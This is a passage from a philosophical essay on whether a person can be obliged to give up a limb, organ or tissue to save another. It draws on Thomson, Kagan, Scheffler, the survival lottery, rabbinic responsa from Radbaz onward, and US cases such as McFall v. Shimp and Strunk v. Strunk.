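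Thomson thinks it would be very kind of the woman to stay, but that she does not have to. Thomson then extends the stay to nine years, and then to the rest of the woman's life. The director argues that the woman must stay because violinists are persons, all persons have a right to life, and this right outweighs anyone's right to decide what happens in and to their body. Thomson expects readers to find his conclusion outrageous and infer that his argument is flawed.

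The violinist has the same moral status as the woman and an equal right to life, so if she may unplug herself, it can't be because he counts for less. Thomson concludes that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body, even if one will die without it. The violinist could have a right to use the woman's kidneys only if she gave it to him, and she did not. Thomson says the same of a patient who will die unless the actor Henry Fonda lays his cool hand on her brow. It would be very nice of him to fly in from the West Coast to do it, but she has no right to have him do so.

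Thomson admits that unplugging the violinist kills him. She suggests that the right to life is a right not to be killed unjustly, and that the woman does him no injustice by withdrawing something he had no right to. She also admits that this definition risks being circular, because we must already know whether unplugging him is unjust to know whether it violates his right to life. The argument therefore relies heavily on the reader's judgment about the case, which is strong when he needs her body for nine years and much weaker when he needs it for a short time.

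Thomson thinks the woman ought to let the violinist stay if he needs only one hour and her health would not suffer, and that refusing would be indecent. She thinks Fonda likewise ought to help if he only has to walk across the room. But she denies that either patient gains a right to help because it is easy to give. A boy who eats a whole box of chocolates in front of his brother is greedy and callous, but he is unjust only if the box was given to both of them.

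Similarly, if the being needed only a drop of its maker's blood, Thomson's view suggests that the maker ought to give it, although the being would have no right to it. Thomson calls someone who does at least this much a "Minimally Decent Samaritan", and gives the example of phoning the police when a neighbour is being attacked. She leaves open whether the law should enforce such small duties, but thinks laws requiring people to make large sacrifices for one another would be highly improper. Boonin (1997) reads her as treating pregnancy as a kind of Good Samaritanism, in which a woman makes a considerable sacrifice to give another what it needs but has no right to.

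Critics have also objected that the violinist case blurs the difference between killing and letting die. They argue that a person may refuse to save someone when doing so would require a great sacrifice, but may not kill him to avoid the same sacrifice. Since most abortions kill the fetus, a right to withhold support would not justify them. Jeff McMahan has argued that a person who withdraws aid he is himself providing usually lets the recipient die rather than kills him. In his example, a Dutch boy keeps a town from flooding by holding his finger in a dike, then gives up after many hours and goes home. If unplugging the violinist likewise lets him die, the case may not justify methods of abortion that attack the fetus directly.

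This is a serious objection to Thomson's defence of abortion, but it does not apply to the maker. The being has never been attached to her, so she would not kill it by refusing. Her refusal is therefore easier to defend than unplugging the violinist.

Critics can also distinguish using a body from removing part of it, since the violinist uses kidneys that stay in place, while the being needs tissue that the maker would never get back. Yet removal can harm the donor less than prolonged use. Someone who gives away a kidney usually leaves hospital within days and lives well with the other one, while someone who spends nine years in bed loses a large part of her life. Thomson's claim that need alone gives nobody a right to another person's body applies to both, but her case does not establish how great a permanent loss someone might still have a duty to accept.

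### Losing a limb to save a stranger

Suppose a machine is pulling a stranger in by his coat. A passer-by can stop it only by jamming his own arm into the gears. If he does, he will lose the arm and the stranger will live.

Consequentialists hold that the passer-by must give up his arm if losing an arm is a smaller loss overall than losing a life. Shelly Kagan has defended this demanding view at length. *Précis of The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1991) describes his book as an attack on two common beliefs. The first is that morality limits the sacrifices it requires people to make for others, and the second is that it forbids certain acts even when they would do the most good. The passer-by may have to give up his arm if the first belief is false, and a bystander could be right to push the hesitating passer-by's arm into the gears if the second is false.

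Kagan knows that most people disagree, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (Kagan, 1984), he complains that philosophers usually permit people to do less than the best without giving any reason for it. He finds that each of several defences proves too much or too little. David Heyd, for example, suggested that a person's reasons for helping others can't be compared in strength with his reasons for pursuing his own ends. That would explain why the passer-by may keep his arm. But it would also let him leave the stranger to die to avoid getting oil on his sleeve, because the two kinds of reason would remain incomparable however small his own interest was.

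Thomas Nagel held that the two kinds of reason can be compared, and that a person's reasons for pursuing his own ends are sometimes stronger. Kagan replies that it is then hard to see why the passer-by may give up his arm, since he would be acting against the stronger reasons. A good defence has to leave him free to choose when helping would mean losing an arm, but still require him to help when it would only dirty his sleeve.

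Heyd also compared requiring someone to work ceaselessly for others with punishing an innocent man to save many lives, and said that justice rules out both. Kagan answers that it can be wrong for society to impose a sacrifice on someone who is morally required to make it himself. He is right, since a person can have a duty that nobody may enforce, and the maker might have such a duty.

### Scheffler's personal prerogative

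Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes a permission that has the flexibility Kagan asks for. Each person has a personal prerogative to give his own interests a certain amount of extra weight, which we can call *M*. The rule is:

A person may decline a sacrifice if *M* × the cost to him is at least as great as the gain to others.

If the loss multiplied by *M* is less than the gain, he must make the sacrifice. The extra weight is optional, so he may always help even when he does not have to.

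Suppose the loss of a life counts as 100 and the loss of an arm as 20. If *M* is 4, the passer-by may count his arm as 80. That is less than 100, so he has a duty to save the stranger. If *M* is 10, he may count it as 200, so he has no duty. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many arms are as bad to lose as a life, and Scheffler calls the mathematical precision "wholly artificial". The table shows what the rule implies when the same arm could save more people.

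| *M* | Weight of the arm | One life (100) | Two lives (200) | Three lives (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | duty | duty | duty |
| 4 | 80 | duty | duty | duty |
| 10 | 200 | may decline | may decline | duty |

When *M* is 1, the passer-by's losses get no extra weight and the rule gives the consequentialist's answer. He can't simply choose a huge *M* to protect his arm, because the same *M* applies to smaller losses. If ruined clothes count as 0.1, an *M* of 1,000 would let the man at the pond leave the child to drown.

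A single value of *M* may not suit every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers letting the extra weight grow with the size of the loss. A person might have to endure a headache if others would gain at least five times as much as he lost, but have to give up his legs only if they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) also proposes replacing Scheffler's fixed proportion. In a note, Scheffler raises and leaves open the possibility that nobody ever has to accept certain losses, such as being tortured to death, however many lives that would save.

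Scheffler's rule also applies to one choice at a time, although small sacrifices can add up. A donor who loses a few days to give bone marrow may hear of another patient the following month, and then another. One solution is to increase *M* as a person's sacrifices accumulate, so that someone who has already given a great deal may refuse in more cases than someone who has given nothing.

The rule may also be stricter for people who are close to each other. Suppose a mother's duty to help her child is five times as strong as her duty to help a stranger. If *M* is 10 for strangers, it is only 2 for her child. Her arm then counts as 40 and the child's life as 100, so she must give up her arm, though she could refuse it to a stranger. Scheffler also allows that people who voluntarily take on an obligation may lose the extra weight for their own interests when deciding whether to fulfil it. On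 either view, the maker might be less free to refuse the being than to refuse a stranger.

Scheffler defends the prerogative on the grounds that people naturally care more about their own lives and projects than an impartial observer would, and that morality should reflect this. Kagan replies that this explains why people want a prerogative but not why they should have one. If people were justified in putting themselves first just because they naturally do, complete selfishness would be justified too. Fiona Woollard offers a reason that fits the limb cases better. If people had to give up their bodies, time and money whenever others would gain slightly more than they would lose, these would not really belong to them. This supports giving some extra weight to a person's claim to his own arm, but it does not determine whether *M* should be 4 or 10.

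Kagan concludes that if nobody can defend the belief that consequentialism demands too much, the belief may be mistaken. He may be right, and people with two healthy arms have a self-interested reason to believe that they may keep them. But Kagan has examined only a few attempts at a defence, and most people would need a very good argument before they accepted that a stranger's need could oblige them to put an arm into a machine. The limb cases moderately support a prerogative of some size but give little guidance about how large it should be.

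### Saving one child or both

A person may be free not to make a sacrifice and yet be required to make it in a certain way if he does. Joe Horton showed this in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) with an example in which a collapsing building is about to crush two children. A man can do nothing, save one child, or save both. He will lose his arms if he saves either child, but saving both will do him no more harm than saving one.

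The man seems to be permitted to do nothing, because losing both arms is a very large sacrifice. It also seems wrong for him to save only one child, since he could save the other without losing anything more. Scheffler's rule supports both judgments. Suppose *M* is 10 and the loss of both arms counts as 40. The man may then count his arms as 400, which is more than the 200 for the two children's lives, so he may do nothing. But if he compares saving one child with saving both, the extra loss to him is zero, and multiplying it by 10 still gives zero, so he has no excuse for not saving the second child. Parfit (1996) discusses a similar choice, in which saving one of a stranger's arms would require the same great sacrifice as saving both.

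The difficulty arises if the man dislikes one of the children and is willing to lose his arms only for the other. Doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, so it seems he should do nothing. But then morality would discourage him from saving a child's life.

Horton's solution is that the man's willingness to lose his arms changes his duty. If he were unwilling to lose them for anyone, he would be allowed to do nothing. Since he is willing to lose them for one child, he can't use their loss as an excuse, so he ought to save both. If he won't save both, he should at least save one.

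Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds two difficulties with Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice must have been willing to make it, so on this view nobody who makes one ever does more than duty requires. The view can also require more of generous people than of selfish ones. It implies that a man who is willing to lose his arms, but also willing to keep them, does wrong if he keeps them, while a man who was never willing to lose them does nothing wrong by keeping them.

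Pummer instead denies that the two judgments imply that the man should save neither child. He supports this with a case in which the rescuer would suffer even more. One button will save a hundred children, and another will save the same hundred and also prevent a different child from losing a foot. Whoever presses either button will drop into a pit of red-hot coals and die in agony. It seems permissible to press neither button, and wrong to press the first when the second would save the foot too. But it would be absurd to tell someone who refuses to press the second button that he must therefore let a hundred children die.

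Pummer holds that the man at the collapsing building ought to save both children or neither, but that if he is not going to save both, he is still permitted to save one. This view keeps the judgment that saving only one is wrong without discouraging him from saving one, and it does not make his duties depend on how generous he is. It therefore seems better than Horton's solution.

The cases concern a donor's choice between ways of helping that require the same sacrifice. They do not show that a donor who has begun to help must continue. If tissue from the maker's arm could save two beings in one operation, without further loss to her, it would be wrong for her to let the surgeons save only one because she disliked the other. She could still refuse the operation altogether if she had no duty to give the arm. Pummer goes further and argues that it is also wrong to give up one's arms to save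 one stranger when the same sacrifice could save five others instead. This claim is more controversial, because the one stranger would have a complaint if the donor chose the five.

### Being free to refuse and being safe from force

A prerogative lets someone refuse to give up an arm, but it does not forbid others to take it. Scheffler discusses a theory that adds this prerogative to an otherwise consequentialist morality, so that people are always permitted to bring about the best result but not always required to. The maker might therefore be free to keep her arm while surgeons were free to take it, if taking it had the best result even after counting the effects on everyone who would then fear surgeons.

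Kagan argues that such a theory permits even more harm than this. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If their prerogative depends only on the size of the losses, Kagan says, it will also let them kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. The same reasoning applies to limbs. Suppose a man will lose his arm unless he kills a stranger for a graft. With *M* at 10, his arm counts as 200 and the stranger's life as 100, so the rule would let him kill the stranger.

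Scheffler replies that Kagan's comparison is misleading because it sets the killing of an uncle against the death of a stranger from an unspecified cause. Refraining from harming people also usually takes much less sacrifice than preventing harm to them. A person may decline to spend all his money on preventing starvation abroad, but that does not permit him to send poisoned food there, since he gives up almost nothing by not sending it. Scheffler also considers adding a ban on harming others when the result would be worse overall. This would stop the man from killing a stranger to save his own arm, but it would not stop surgeons from taking one person's arm to save another person's life. Only a ban on harming people even for a greater good would protect the maker from such surgeons.

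### The survival lottery

John Harris challenged that restriction in "The Survival Lottery" (1975). In his example, one patient will die without a new heart and another without new lungs, and no organs are available from the dead. The patients point out that doctors could save them both by killing one healthy person. They ask why that person should live when two equally innocent people must die.

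Harris imagines a lottery that would make the choice fair. Everyone receives a number, and when doctors have two or more patients who need transplants and no other suitable organs, a computer picks a healthy person's number at random. The doctors then kill that person and distribute the organs. If the transplants work reliably, fewer people will die and each person will have a better chance of reaching old age, so someone who fears being picked should fear disease even more.

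Peter Singer objected to the lottery on the grounds that people would take less care of their health if they could rely on getting other people's organs. Harris could exclude patients who had caused their own illness, but doctors would often struggle to identify them. This is a good objection to running the lottery in practice, but it does not explain why the lottery would be wrong if people looked after themselves just as well as before.

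A more basic objection is that the doctors would kill one person and use his body to benefit others, whereas disease kills the patients if the doctors do nothing. The patients will reply that the doctors choose who lives either way. This reply is hard to reject without distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who accepts that distinction can say that doctors who leave the healthy man's organs inside him aren't withholding a public supply from the sick.

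Someone who accepts this objection may still be unsure about a less drastic lottery. The survival lottery kills the people it picks, but a kidney lottery would leave nearly everyone it picked alive and healthy. If only killing is ruled out, the state might still be allowed to take a kidney or a limb.

### Whether the state could take eyes or kidneys

Robert Nozick and other defenders of self-ownership hold that the state may not take a person's kidney for the same reason it may not enslave someone. G. A. Cohen questioned this explanation in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) with a hypothetical case. Suppose everyone is born without eyes and the state gives each baby a pair. Some adults later lose both eyes and can see again only if they receive an eye from a sighted person. The state could hold a lottery to choose which sighted people must give up an eye.

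Cohen expects people to dislike this lottery as much as one for natural eyes, even though the state supplied the eyes and may still own them. He suggests that they object to severe interference in someone's life, not to a breach of self-ownership. His example weakens the self-ownership argument by suggesting that people can object to the lottery without believing that anybody owns himself, but it is not by itself a strong argument for taking eyes. A defender of self-ownership can reply that the eyes became part of the person once he had grown up with them, but then the objection depends on his connection to his body and not on where he got it.

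Cécile Fabre defends the compulsory taking of body parts in *Whose Body Is It Anyway?* (2006). She holds that justice entitles people to the material resources they need for a minimally flourishing life, even if the state has to tax others to provide them. Because people can be ill, as they can be poor, through no fault of their own, she argues that if the poor may have a right to other people's money, the sick may have a right to other people's body parts, including parts of living people. She adds that no one is required to give so much that their own life falls below the same minimum.

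Fabre's limit rules out taking a healthy person's heart, but it could allow the state to take a kidney from someone who would live well without it. An arm is a harder case because many people with one arm have flourishing lives, but a violinist who lost an arm might lose the work she had built her life around.

Someone who believes in self-ownership will reject Fabre's comparison between money and bodies. Thomson makes the related point that if Jones has taken Smith's coat, and both men need it to keep from freezing, a bystander who says he can't choose between them is not being impartial. But people also own the money that states tax, so ownership alone does not explain why kidneys are different.

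When the state takes part of someone's salary, it leaves her body as it was and lets her decide how to live with less. To take her arm, someone must hold her still and cut into her, and the loss changes how she washes, works and touches other people. Quinn's claim that a person's body is part of her explains this difference better than the claim that she owns it. Fabre can fairly answer that a serious illness also invades the body, and that money can matter more to someone's life than a spare kidney does. The body's link to the person is therefore a strong reason against taking an arm, a weaker one against taking a kidney, and the weakest against taking a little blood.

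## Religious and court rulings on giving up part of one's body

Rabbis and judges have also had to rule on whether someone must give up part of his body to save another person. Unlike philosophers, they couldn't leave the question open, and they had to justify their answers under existing law. Their rulings are a useful check on the hypothetical cases because a judge can't choose the facts to suit a theory. But rabbis start from the Bible and the Talmud, the central collection of early rabbinic law and debate, while American judges start from common law and earlier decisions, and some readers will accept neither starting point. A court also decides only what the law will enforce, which may be much less than what a person ought to do.

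### The ruler who demanded a limb

In the sixteenth century, someone wrote to Rabbi David ibn Zimra, known as Radbaz, who led the Jewish community in Egypt, to ask whether a Jew must let a ruler cut off one of his limbs, which would not kill him, to stop the ruler from killing a fellow Jew. *Kidney Transplants*, an opinion from the Central Conference of American Rabbis, a Reform organisation, suggests that such cases may really have occurred under the Egyptian pashas.

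Jewish law already included a duty to aid. Leviticus forbids people to stand idly by the blood of their neighbour, and the Talmud applies this to anyone who sees another person drowning or being attacked by bandits or a wild animal. The onlooker must help, and must hire others if he can't do it alone. Kirschenbaum, in *The Bystander’s Duty to Rescue in Jewish Law*, explains that courts did not flog people who broke this rule, because they flogged only for forbidden acts and this was a failure to act. The duty was still a legal one, and a rescuer could sue the person he had saved for what the rescue cost him. The man in the letter therefore had a duty to help his fellow, but it was unclear whether that duty included giving up a limb.

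The letter quoted an argument that he did. It came from Menahem Recanati, an Italian jurist and mystic who died early in the fourteenth century, and it relied on the laws of the Sabbath. Jews may not work on the Sabbath, but they must break it to save a life. Linzer, in *Living Organ Donation in Halakha*, traces the rest of the argument to a Talmudic passage about a man with a sore eye. He may have it treated on the Sabbath, because the rabbis believed that the eye was connected to the heart and that the illness might kill him. This implies that he could not break the Sabbath to save a limb whose loss he would survive. The argument is then:

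Saving a life comes before keeping the Sabbath, which comes before saving a limb. Saving a life therefore comes before saving a limb, so a man must give up his limb to save a life.

If a life, a Sabbath and a limb all belong on one scale of importance, the conclusion follows, because anything more important than the Sabbath is also more important than whatever the Sabbath outranks. Consequentialists compare losses in a similar way when they ask whether an arm is worth less than a life.

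### Radbaz's answers

Radbaz replied that the man did not have to agree. *Sale of Organs From Living Donor for Transplant* (Rappoport, 2000) arranges his answers as a series of fallback positions, so someone who rejects one still has to deal with the next.

Radbaz first answered that the Sabbath rule concerns a limb a man is already losing to disease or accident, a misfortune from heaven, rather than one he sacrifices. The rule limits what he may do to save it. Radbaz had never heard of a rule that a man must bring such a loss on himself for someone else's sake. This is his best answer. A sentry may not leave his post to save his own frostbitten fingers, though he might leave it to save a drowning man, and he still wouldn't necessarily owe the drowning man his fingers. The rules about his post determine which emergencies excuse him from it, not how much of himself he must give up in one.

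Radbaz then argues in *Responsa du Radbaz tome 3, réponse 627* that even if a man can live without the limb, he may bleed to death from the amputation. He recalls seeing a man die from fine scratches made on his ear to let a little blood. He also appeals to the biblical rule of an eye for an eye, which the rabbis read as requiring payment, partly because a court that put out a man's eye might kill him and so take a life for an eye. If they worried about that with a burn or a bruise, Radbaz says, they would worry more about an amputation.

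Some of the other answers depend on rabbinic rules of reasoning. A court may not punish anyone on the basis of an inference from a lesser case to a greater one, and Radbaz could think of no greater punishment than losing a limb. This argument seems weak, since the man who would lose the limb isn't accused of anything. Radbaz also held that a man must spend his money to save his fellow but need not endanger his limbs. Rappoport explains that people owe Sabbath observance to God without limit, whereas the duty to save a life lets the rescuer consider his own risks too.

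People may break the lesser, rabbinic Sabbath laws to save a limb, and Radbaz takes this as evidence that losing one is serious. His argument puzzled even Rappoport, because only a danger to life permits breaking the biblical laws, which on its face suggests the opposite. Rappoport explains this by treating the loss of a limb as a partial death. In the Talmud, a thief who lets a stolen animal waste away is told that half-killing it is no different from killing it. On Rappoport's view, a man who gives up his arm loses part of his life, not just something he owns. Warren Quinn's claim that a person's body is part of her leads to a similar conclusion.

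Finally, Radbaz quotes a verse from Proverbs that describes wisdom, and so the Torah, as having "ways of pleasantness". He concludes that the Torah's laws must agree with reason and good sense. He finds it inconceivable that a man should have to let someone blind him, or cut off his hand or foot, to save another person's life. If that is right, any argument for requiring the sacrifice must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it. Thomson reasons the same way when she infers from the violinist's case that the hospital director's argument is flawed. Kagan would ask both of them why an unwelcome conclusion should count against the argument for it, which the verse does not explain.

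Radbaz ruled that the man did not have to give up his limb, but he called doing so an act of piety and said that whoever could bear it was fortunate. Philosophers would call the sacrifice supererogatory. But if it might kill the man, Radbaz called him a "pious fool", reasoning that a possible danger to oneself comes before a certain danger to someone else. The Talmud uses this insult for a man who refuses to rescue a drowning woman because it would be immodest to look at her.

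Like Scheffler's prerogative, Radbaz's position lets a person refuse a large sacrifice, but Radbaz approves less of people who choose to make one. Scheffler would let someone take a one-in-ten risk of death to save another person for certain, which Radbaz seems to condemn as foolish in the responsum. In another responsum, which Linzer describes, Radbaz distinguishes degrees of risk. A person must attempt a rescue when the danger to him is minimal, may attempt it when his chance of dying is below half, and should not when the danger is extreme. Giving up a limb, however, is voluntary even when the danger is small.

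The original answer also contains a tension. If every cut may kill, every man who gives up a limb risks his life, and it is hard to see how any of them could be pious rather than foolish. Rappoport suggests that Radbaz must have meant a medically significant risk. Bleich, in *Compelling Tissue Donations* (1993), a study of whether Jewish law can require people to donate, also takes the praise seriously. Amputation in the sixteenth century was far more dangerous than most operations are now, so if Radbaz admired a man who accepted one, he must have thought that only a high risk made the sacrifice foolish.

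### Rabbis who thought the man must agree

Recanati had reported only that "some say" the man must let the ruler cut off his limb, but people still held this view after Radbaz criticized it. On 23 June 1800, Salomo Jessurun considered the same question in Amsterdam, with a Sultan as the ruler, and decided that the man had to agree, according to the summary in Pri Ets Haim Amsterdam Responsa's *PEH872*. He repeated the Sabbath argument, adding that the Sabbath laws are stricter than the rule against voluntary mutilation. He also held that a person must even endanger himself to save a life, and quoted the saying that whoever saves one soul in Israel preserves an entire world.

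Jessurun's claim about danger had respectable support. In a story from the Palestinian Talmud, the less authoritative of the two Talmuds, kidnappers have seized a rabbi and are likely to kill him. One colleague gives him up for dead. Another, Resh Lakish, says he will kill or be killed, and goes to rescue him. Joseph Karo, who compiled the standard code of Jewish law in the sixteenth century, concluded in two of his commentaries that people must take such risks, because the victim's death is certain and the rescuer's is only possible. He left this out of the code, and most later authorities rejected it. Some of them thought Resh Lakish had done more than the law required.

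Karo's reason is good when the risk is small, but it applies only to possible losses, and in the ruler's case the man will certainly lose his limb. Someone could agree that a swimmer must risk a dangerous current to reach a drowning child and still deny that he must let someone cut off his leg. Jessurun's best argument for the amputation itself is therefore the one from the Sabbath, and he seems to have had no answer to Radbaz's objection that the Sabbath rule does not address sacrifices.

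### Kidneys, marrow and blood

Transplants gave Radbaz's responsum a practical use. Bleich thinks Radbaz states his conclusion without explaining it when he appeals to pleasant ways, so Bleich bases an explanation on the rules about money. A person need not spend more than a fifth of his wealth to fulfil a positive commandment, such as performing a ritual, but he must give up all of it rather than break a prohibition. Rabbis disagree about which limit applies to saving a life. Under either limit, nobody has to bear a burden that he would spend everything he owned to avoid, and Bleich assumes a reasonable person would spend that much to keep a limb.

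The test's advantage over a bare appeal to intuition is that it gives different answers for different parts of the body. Marrow donors lose between 3 and 5% of their marrow and replace it within two or three weeks, usually with nothing worse than a sore pelvis. The main danger is the general anaesthetic, which at the time killed about 1 patient in 10,000 overall, and probably far fewer healthy young adults. People accept that risk for cosmetic surgery. Bleich concludes that someone whose marrow or blood would save a life must give it.

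The test would give odd results if it used each person's own fortune. A billionaire who would rather lose a finger than her whole fortune would have to give up the finger, while a beggar who would give all he had to avoid a week of soreness could keep his marrow. Bleich mostly avoids this by asking what people in general would pay, but then the comparison with money matters less, and the answer depends on how bad it seems to lose each part.

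Halperin (2011), in *Organ Transplants from Living Donors*, draws nearly the same line. People must give blood to save a life, but giving a kidney is meritorious but not required, partly because the operation and recovery are painful. Eliezer Waldenberg, who advised a Jerusalem hospital on Jewish law, was more cautious about danger and ruled that even blood donation was not compulsory. He at first opposed kidney donation by living people, then allowed that it might be acceptable if the donor was likely to survive. Ovadia Yosef, a former Sephardic Chief Rabbi of Israel, reviewed the medical evidence in 1976 and approved such donations. Later, a rabbi wrote on the website Yeshiva Beit Midrash about his own plan to give a kidney. The authority he consulted told him that he did not have to do it, but that it was a very great good deed and he should tell as many people as possible.

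The CCAR opinion concerns two middle-aged sisters who were not on friendly terms. One needed a kidney, and the other was the most likely match. The rabbi who answered found that the healthy sister had no duty to donate. He added that if she was not completely willing, it would be wrong to press her too insistently, since the operation might harm her and might not save her sister. If he is right, a person may have a claim to decide without persistent pressure from relatives, as well as a claim not to have her kidney taken by force.

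Waldenberg objected to kidney donation because he held that a person's body is a loan from God, which the donor has no right to harm seriously. He treated people's lack of ownership over their bodies as a reason against taking their organs, rather than as a reason to give others a stronger claim to them. Like Cohen's example of the state-supplied eyes, his ruling suggests that the objection to taking organs need not rest on self-ownership.

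Halperin also asks whether a patient may take by force what someone else ought to give. His example is a patient with a rare blood type who will die unless the only known donor, who refuses, gives blood. Taking the blood would be both theft and injury. Jewish law allows nearly every prohibition to be broken to save a life, but this may not extend to theft and injury here, because the rescuer would be breaking those prohibitions at a third person's expense. One medieval authority classed injuries that cause severe mental suffering with killing, which is forbidden even to save a life. Halperin reports continuing disagreement about the underlying principles, but concludes that a patient may not save himself by compelling someone else to donate an organ. There is at least one dissenting view, in a medieval gloss that permits a person to cut off someone else's limb to save his own life. The gloss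 is cited in a longer version of Bleich's study on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts.

### McFall v. Shimp

The best-known court case is *McFall v. Shimp* (1978), from the Pennsylvania Court of Common Pleas. Robert McFall had a rare bone marrow disease and would probably die without a transplant. His cousin David Shimp was the only suitable donor found among his relatives. Shimp agreed to donate, according to Bleich, but then changed his mind. McFall asked for an injunction requiring Shimp to undergo further tests and eventually the transplant.

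McFall's lawyers could find no precedent. They relied on an English statute almost 700 years old, from which the court derived some of its powers. They asked whether society may infringe one person's right to "bodily security" if that is the only way to save another person's life. Judge John Flaherty refused to grant the order on 26 July. McFall died about two weeks later.

Flaherty began with the common-law rule that nobody has a legal duty to rescue another person. He admitted that the rule looks revolting, but thought it followed from the principles of a society that puts respect for the individual first and exists to protect each person from invasion by others. The order would have required officials to make Shimp submit while doctors took living tissue from him. Flaherty compared this to having society "sink its teeth into the jugular vein" of one member to feed another, and he mentioned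 the swastika and the Inquisition. He also feared that once courts made such orders, nobody could say where they would stop.

Judge Flaherty still called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible", though he wrote that the decision was morally Shimp's to make. Bleich would agree with the criticism, since he thinks people must give marrow to save a life. Flaherty thus treated donating as a duty that nobody could enforce by cutting into the person who had it. He did not say whether McFall could have sued for money, so it remains possible that a person could owe damages for refusing a donation that no court would force.

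The rule against duties to rescue is the weaker of the judge's two main grounds. It would also excuse a man who watched a child drown in a shallow pond, and many people think the law should not excuse him. Vermont and Minnesota had already changed the rule or would soon do so, though with fines of only $100 or $200. Bleich notes that nobody could fairly read even those laws as permitting an invasion of someone's body, so a legislature could abolish the rule and leave Shimp's protection in place. The fear about where to stop is not decisive either, because judges regularly draw finer distinctions than the one between marrow, which grows back, and an arm, which does not.

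The objection to forcible extraction is much stronger, and it would still hold if both the rescue rule and the risks of surgery changed. Flaherty was right that enforcing the order would have required someone to hold Shimp down if he kept refusing, though he put the objection in terms of horror, which can mislead people. Forcible extraction would be even worse for the woman who made the being, because her arm would never grow back as Shimp's marrow would have.

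### Pregnant women who refused surgery

Shimp played no part in causing his cousin's existence or illness. A pregnant woman is more like a maker, and American courts have decided several times whether doctors may operate on her against her will for the sake of the fetus.

In June 1987, Angela Carder was about 26 weeks pregnant and dying of cancer in a Washington hospital. A judge ordered a caesarean although it was unclear whether she consented, and she had at one point said she did not want it. The baby died within hours and Carder died two days later. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals set the order aside in *In re A.C.* (1990). It held that the patient decides in virtually every case, and that if she can't, the court must try to work out what she would have chosen. The judges cited *McFall* and said that a fetus could not have a stronger claim to someone's body than a person already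 born.

An Illinois court went further in *In re Baby Boy Doe* (1994). Doctors believed a fetus was getting too little oxygen through the placenta and advised an immediate caesarean. The mother refused on religious grounds. The court held that judges should not weigh a competent woman's refusal of such an operation against the interests of the fetus. The boy was born without surgery and appeared healthy.

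Other judges have ordered caesareans. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Georgia let stand an order for Jessie Mae Jefferson to have one, after her doctors said they were 99% certain that the child could not survive a vaginal birth. She delivered safely without the operation. In 1999 a federal judge in Florida rejected a claim for damages by Laura Pemberton, whom officials had taken from her home for a court-ordered caesarean. Jefferson's delivery shows that doctors' forecasts can be wrong, but a court that refused to order a caesarean only for that reason would have no grounds to refuse when the forecast was certain.

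Abortion law is a larger exception. Thomson complained in 1971 that the law compelled women to be Good Samaritans to fetuses while it compelled nobody else to be even minimally decent. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives no right to abortion, and many states now forbid most abortions. A woman in those states may have to let another being use her body for months. Defenders of the bans can reply, as Thomson's critics did, that most abortions kill the fetus, whereas Shimp only failed to save his cousin. If that is the relevant difference, a maker who refuses to give up part of their body is in Shimp's position. Someone who rejects the distinction between killing and letting die has to choose between the bans and the ruling in *McFall*.

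### Donors who could not consent

Courts have permitted doctors to take organs from living people who did not meaningfully agree. In the Kentucky case of *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), Tommy Strunk needed a kidney, and his brother Jerry, a mentally disabled man who could not legally consent, was a suitable donor. A lower court found that Jerry depended on Tommy so much that Tommy's death would harm him more than losing a kidney, and it authorised the transplant. The appeal judges upheld the decision by four votes to three.

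The appeal judges relied heavily on "substituted judgment", in which a court tries to decide as the person would if he were able to. English judges had developed the idea for cases about money. In 1846 one of them allowed an annuity from a mentally ill earl's estate to his old servant, satisfied that the earl would have approved. The dissenting judge in *Strunk* clearly thought that taking Jerry's kidney was a much more serious matter. He said that his sympathies were torn, but he remembered a government that had experimented on human bodies, and he would have required conclusive proof that the operation would benefit Jerry significantly.

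Later courts disagreed. A Connecticut judge allowed a seven-year-old to give a kidney to her identical twin in *Hart v. Brown* (1972), after hearing that she would suffer greatly if her sister died. A Texas court approved a transplant in *Little v. Little* (1979), partly because donors often gain self-esteem. But the Louisiana court in *In re Richardson* (1973) refused to allow a transplant because state law did not let anyone give away a child's property, and the judges found it inconceivable that the law protected a child's organs less. Wisconsin's Supreme Court refused to let surgeons take a kidney from a man with catatonic schizophrenia for his sister. In 1988, Israel's Supreme Court overturned permission for a 39-year-old mentally disabled man to give a kidney to his 65-year-old father. The father cared for him and kept him out of an institution, but the judges doubted that the benefit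 to the son was clear enough.

In *Curran v. Bosze* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to order a test of whether three-year-old twins could donate bone marrow to their twelve-year-old half-brother, Jean-Pierre Bosze, who had leukaemia. Tests on several relatives had found no match, and his father sued after the twins' mother, Nancy Curran, refused to have them tested. The court held that nobody could say what the twins would have chosen, since three-year-olds have not yet formed any values, so it considered only their own interests. Donating would not help them physically. The judges thought it might help them psychologically if they already had a close relationship with Jean-Pierre, but found no such relationship. The twins would also have had to go through the operation without the support of the only caretaker they knew. Jean-Pierre died while a request to reconsider the decision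 was pending.

In all these cases, judges asked whether the donor would benefit or would presumably want to donate. None who allowed a transplant said openly that the recipient's need was enough. Some of the benefits they found look too convenient, and a seven-year-old's interest in a happy family might not have persuaded anyone if her sister had been healthy. Still, even judges who badly wanted to save the patient felt they had to justify the operation to the donor.

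Shimp could refuse and kept his marrow, but Jerry Strunk lost a kidney because other people decided for him. If supra-persons came to regard ordinary humans as incapable of reasoning, as Robert Sparrow feared, they might not need to reject bodily integrity, because they could appoint guardians to decide for humans.

### Vaccines, blood tests and bullets

Governments sometimes intrude on the bodies of competent adults for other people's benefit. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring adults in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to be vaccinated against smallpox during an outbreak. Henning Jacobson had refused and was fined $5. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the court allowed police to have a doctor take blood from a suspected drunk driver who objected. But in *Winston v. Lee* (1985), it would not let Virginia put a robbery suspect under general anaesthetic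 to remove a bullet from his chest, although the bullet might have been evidence against him.

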